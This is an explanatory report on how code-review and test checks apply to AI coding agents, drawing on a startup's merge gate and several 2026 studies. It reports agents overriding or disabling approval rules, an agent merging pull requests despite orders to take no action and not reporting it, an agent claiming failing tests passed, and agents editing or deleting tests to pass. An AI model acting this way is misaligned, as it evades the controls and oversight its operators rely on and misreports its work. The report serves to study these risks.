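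An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can likewise watch for misuse and withdraw the model if necessary, though this means monitoring what its users do. A company cannot recall a model such as Llama 4 once people have downloaded it. Serious harm can also occur before a problem is discovered. Volkswagen's rigged diesel cars, sold from the 2009 model year onwards, polluted the air for years before the EPA acted. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, withdrawing it afterwards would not undo the harm.

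## Coding agents and the checks on their work

AI models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, so checks on code often apply to a model's work rather than a human engineer's. These models work as coding agents, which can edit files, run tests and submit the result with little supervision. An agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues can inspect before anyone merges it.

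Like human engineers, agents generally meet requirements that software enforces and sometimes ignore those that are only written down. The larger change is in human review, where people now approve more work without comment, and an approval under a person's name may have come from an agent.

### A merge gate at a small company

In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied Bashi AI, a London startup whose software analyses borrowers' financial documents for credit funds. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a firm protects its clients' data, and wanted its records to show who had approved each change. Manji is the company's technical lead and directed many of the agents in the study.

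The engineering team had three people. Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at once. Some sessions wrote code, one coordinated the work and merged it, and another reviewed colleagues' changes. The sessions had no GitHub accounts of their own and used Manji's, which could also approve changes and alter the rules.

The merge gate let a change into the main version of the code only if an account other than the author's had approved it and a required test run had passed. If anyone added new code after an approval, GitHub cancelled the approval. From 3 October 2026 the gate stayed on for everyone, including administrators. By 16 October, 263 changes had gone through it, not counting routine updates by a bot. Manji rechecked GitHub's records and found that all 263 had an approval and a passing test run for the exact version merged.

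But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from an agent using Manji's account. An engineer's account approved the other 192, but 185 of those were opened from Manji's account, nearly always by an agent. One of the two engineers also used agents to read the code and draft reviews, then checked the agents' findings and decided whether to approve.

### What an approval still proved

The records reliably showed which account had approved a change, which version it had approved, and that the tests had passed first. This ruled out approvals of outdated code and merges despite failed tests. However, the records could not establish separation of duties because they did not show whether a person had made the decision.

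In some of the 71 approvals, an agent passed on a decision that Manji had made, and in others Manji left the decision to the agent. Manji kept no record of which were which, so 27% is the share of merges where it is unknown who made the decision, not the share without human review.

The gate also did not check comments that reviewers attached to approvals. Shortly after the study period, an engineer approved two agent-built changes on condition that someone fix a particular error. GitHub counted both approvals as ordinary ones, and Manji's account merged the changes without the fix.

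Manji proposes giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from a list of people, but had not yet tried this. Distinguishing human approvals from AI approvals is becoming more important because, since September 2026, GitHub's AI reviewer has been able to submit approvals that count towards the number a project requires.

### Agents with the power to change the rules

Before the gate's perfect record began, agents and scripts repeatedly loosened or switched off the approval rule. On 25 September an agent extended the rule to administrators. About an hour later another agent undid this, merged nine changes with its helpers, and then restored it. On 29 September a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the rule ten seconds later. During emergency security work over the next two days, scripts switched enforcement off before individual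 merges and back on afterwards.

Of the 59 merges between 28 September and 2 October, 17 broke the company's rule. Thirteen of these received approval afterwards, and four never did. All but one took place under the recorded emergency, so they look more like overrides than evasion. Manji found that agents had made every gate change in the saved transcripts, but the transcripts do not establish who decided on each one. The agents were using an account that could change the gate's settings, so the gate was not a hard block for them.

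On 1 October, while the gate was not being enforced, a merge script misread GitHub's test results and recorded four changes as passing. Three had failed and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge, so the gate would have stopped all four.

An earlier incident is clearer evidence of an agent disobeying. In August Manji told an agent to do research, report back and take no action. The agent merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third, and Manji found out from a routine query rather than from the agent's report. Of 45 standing corrections that agents received in the following weeks, 35 existed only as written instructions, and only three were fully enforced by technical means. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, in most cases working around a restriction instead of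 stopping.

Agents can also act faster than the checks. On 14 October, one agent merged seven pull requests in 58 seconds into working branches, which hold unfinished code. Each merge changed the code in the next pull request, so six went through with outdated approvals and before their tests had started. The merges broke no rule, because the gate protected only the main version and the versions released to customers. The combined change then needed a new approval and a new test run to enter the main version, and it got both.

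### Merging with checks failing or absent

When a project doesn't require anyone to wait for the tests, the person who merges an agent's work decides whether to heed them. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) studied 6,819 accepted agent pull requests from open-source projects, with data up to August 2025. It compared core developers, defined as the fifth of developers with the highest share of their project's activity, with occasional contributors. The results below cover the 6,337 pull requests that the same person assigned to an agent and merged.

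| State of the automated checks at the merge | Core developers | Occasional contributors |
|---|---|---|
| All passed | 51.2% | 43.1% |
| At least one did not pass | 16.5% | 20.0% |
| None had run | 11.2% | 19.1% |

The percentages do not add up to 100%, so they are only a rough guide. The second row may also overstate the number of real failures, because the study counts skipped or cancelled checks as failures. The clearest difference is in the last row, where occasional contributors were nearly twice as likely to merge work that no automated check had tested. Some of that gap could come from differences between their projects, since some projects may not have automated tests.

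In one case GitHub's agent, Copilot, told a developer that all the tests were passing when they were not. After further attempts, the developer knowingly accepted the work with two checks still failing, as XTech's developers did when they overrode their secret scanner. The study did not include pull requests written by people, so it cannot show whether developers are more lenient towards agents than towards people.

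### How a test can pass while the code is wrong

A passing test is only as good as what it checks. Programmers often replace a real component, such as a database or a payment service, with a mock, a stand-in that gives prepared answers. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, and nobody has to charge a real card. Suppose an agent writes this function for an online shop:

```
def pay(order, bank):
    return bank.charge(order.total)
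```

The order's total is in dollars, but the real payment service expects cents. A customer who buys something for $25 will therefore pay 25 cents. The agent then tests the function with a mock bank:

```
bank = Mock()
bank.charge.return_value = "paid"
assert pay(order, bank) == "paid"
```

The second line makes the mock return "paid" for any amount. The third checks that the function returns "paid", which it does, so the test passes. Checking that the function requested a charge of 25 would not help, because whoever wrote the test misunderstood the units in the same way. A test that checked the amount charged in the payment company's trial system would find the mistake.

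Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, looked for mocks in more than 1.2 million commits from 2025. Among commits that added or changed tests, 36% of those by agents introduced a mock, compared with 26% of other commits. In projects where agents had made 10 to 49 commits, the typical shares within a project were 27% for agents and 24% for others, a negligible difference. In projects where agents had made at least 50, the shares were 36% and 28%, which the researchers class as a small effect.

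### Agents' tests compared with people's

*Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) reports that the share of agent pull requests that include tests rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July, largely because of OpenAI's agent Codex. These figures don't measure the quality of the tests.

*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison of quality. It covers 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects and compares agent-supported pull requests with others in the same project, adjusting for the size of the change. In a typical project, 55.0% of the agent-supported pull requests changed test code, compared with 45.8% of the others.

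The researchers detected no difference between agents and people in how often a new test created mocks, although the range of uncertainty was wide. This need not contradict Hora and Robbes, who counted commits rather than individual tests. Agents add new tests more often than people do and revise old ones less often, so they have a chance to introduce a mock in more of their commits, even if each new test is no more likely to create one.

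The agents did better on one measure, the share of new tests with no explicit check of the result, which was 6.4% in agent-supported work and 10.6% in the other work. A test without such a check fails only if the program crashes. The researchers did not count checks placed in a separate helper function. People place checks there more often than agents do, so the real difference may be smaller.

In pull requests that changed only tests, agents' new or revised tests ran 44.5% of the code in the components they touched, compared with 55.6% for people's tests. This result needs confirmation because only 11 projects had such pull requests from both groups. When pull requests also changed the program itself, the researchers detected no difference between agents' and people's tests in how much of the changed code they ran.

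### Satisfying the test instead of the task

An agent can also make a failing test pass by changing the test. Milanese and colleagues cite earlier reports of agents that edited the expected answer or deleted the test instead of fixing the code. In their own data, deletion was less common in agent-supported work than in other work. The most obvious way to weaken a test while revising it is to remove all its explicit checks. They found this in 0.79% of the tests revised in agent-supported work and 0.49% of those revised in other work.

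Both rates are low, and a few projects account for most of the cases. Some cases may be harmless, such as when a programmer moves a check into another function. The researchers conclude that they cannot tell from their data whether agents weaken tests more often than people do. The data cover only merged work, so they exclude attempts that a reviewer rejected. Subtler changes, such as replacing a correct expected answer with a wrong one, would not count as lost checks.

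Agents also have trouble with tests that pass when they should not. Milanese and colleagues describe an experiment in which three coding agents were good at repairing failing tests. The agents did worst on outdated tests that still passed but no longer checked what the program was supposed to do. Unlike a failing test, an outdated test that passes does not prompt an agent to keep working.

### Reviewers with twice as much to read

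Human reviewers might catch these faults, but they now have far more code to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, ten months later, output per developer had roughly doubled and the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. It had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as much to review.

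People reviewed 68% of pull requests after the change, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. The total number of pull requests also grew, so the table converts these shares into counts for every 100 pull requests the company had before the change.

| What people did | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed it without a written comment | 50 | 146 |
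| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People therefore commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. AI review filled much of the gap, rising from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. The company itself had begun to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so the developers were not necessarily evading review.

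The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, which is some evidence that the company could manage with less human review. But He and colleagues point out that this measure of quality misses many defects and incidents. For example, engineers won't reverse a change if nobody has noticed the fault in it.

Reviewers did not give AI-written work less scrutiny than other work. When the researchers compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge. The thinner reviews seem to come from the volume of work rather than greater trust in AI. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they trusted AI-written pull requests less at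 first but described checking them in much the same ways as human-written ones.

### How much agent work goes unreviewed

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests in popular open-source projects. But in projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, a person visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. The 61% is therefore better evidence of how little these projects record of their reviews than of how they treat agents. Some maintainers may also have read the code without leaving a comment.

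The reviews differed more in content. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with less than 2% of those on people's work. A manager who counts comments could mistake these instructions for an evaluation of the code.

Differences between contributors can also distort the comparison. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations, most of them AI developers, and found that the review rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower than for other pull requests. The gap disappeared when it weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people caused the gap. One person who runs dozens of agents can submit more code than colleagues have time to read.

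### Patience, careers and training

Some checks should work better on agents than on people. The compliance budget explains why a tired engineer skips a tedious step, but an agent doesn't run out of patience. XTech's developers needed many attempts to remove a secret, whereas an agent could keep trying while its operator did something else. Once Bashi AI enforced its gate in October, the merge script waited for the required tests before merging anything into the main version. Waiting still uses computing time and delays the work, so the operator may run out of patience.

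The same persistence makes a weak test easier to game. An agent can try many versions of the code until one passes, perhaps for the wrong reason, whereas a person who is stuck might ask a colleague whether the test is wrong. An agent also has no career at stake, so a penalty for breaking a rule falls on its operator or the company. The threat of a penalty can still affect how carefully they supervise the agent.

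Training may matter more than instructions or supervision. If a developer rewards a model whenever the tests pass, training reinforces whatever made them pass, whether the model wrote a correct program or weakened a test. Engineers also respond to targets, as Goodhart's law predicts, but they usually have other reasons to care whether the product works. The studies of pull requests cannot separate the effect of training from the effects of instructions and supervision, because they record only the finished work.

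A trained habit can also appear in every copy of a model. Engineers make different mistakes, so a second engineer has a good chance of noticing what the first one missed. If the same model writes and reviews a change, it may overlook the same fault both times, and a person who only verifies the reviewing agent's findings may overlook it too. Both engineers at Bashi AI told Manji that their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code in front of them. One of them ran a new test five times on a local machine, and it failed three times, although it had passed in the automated check.
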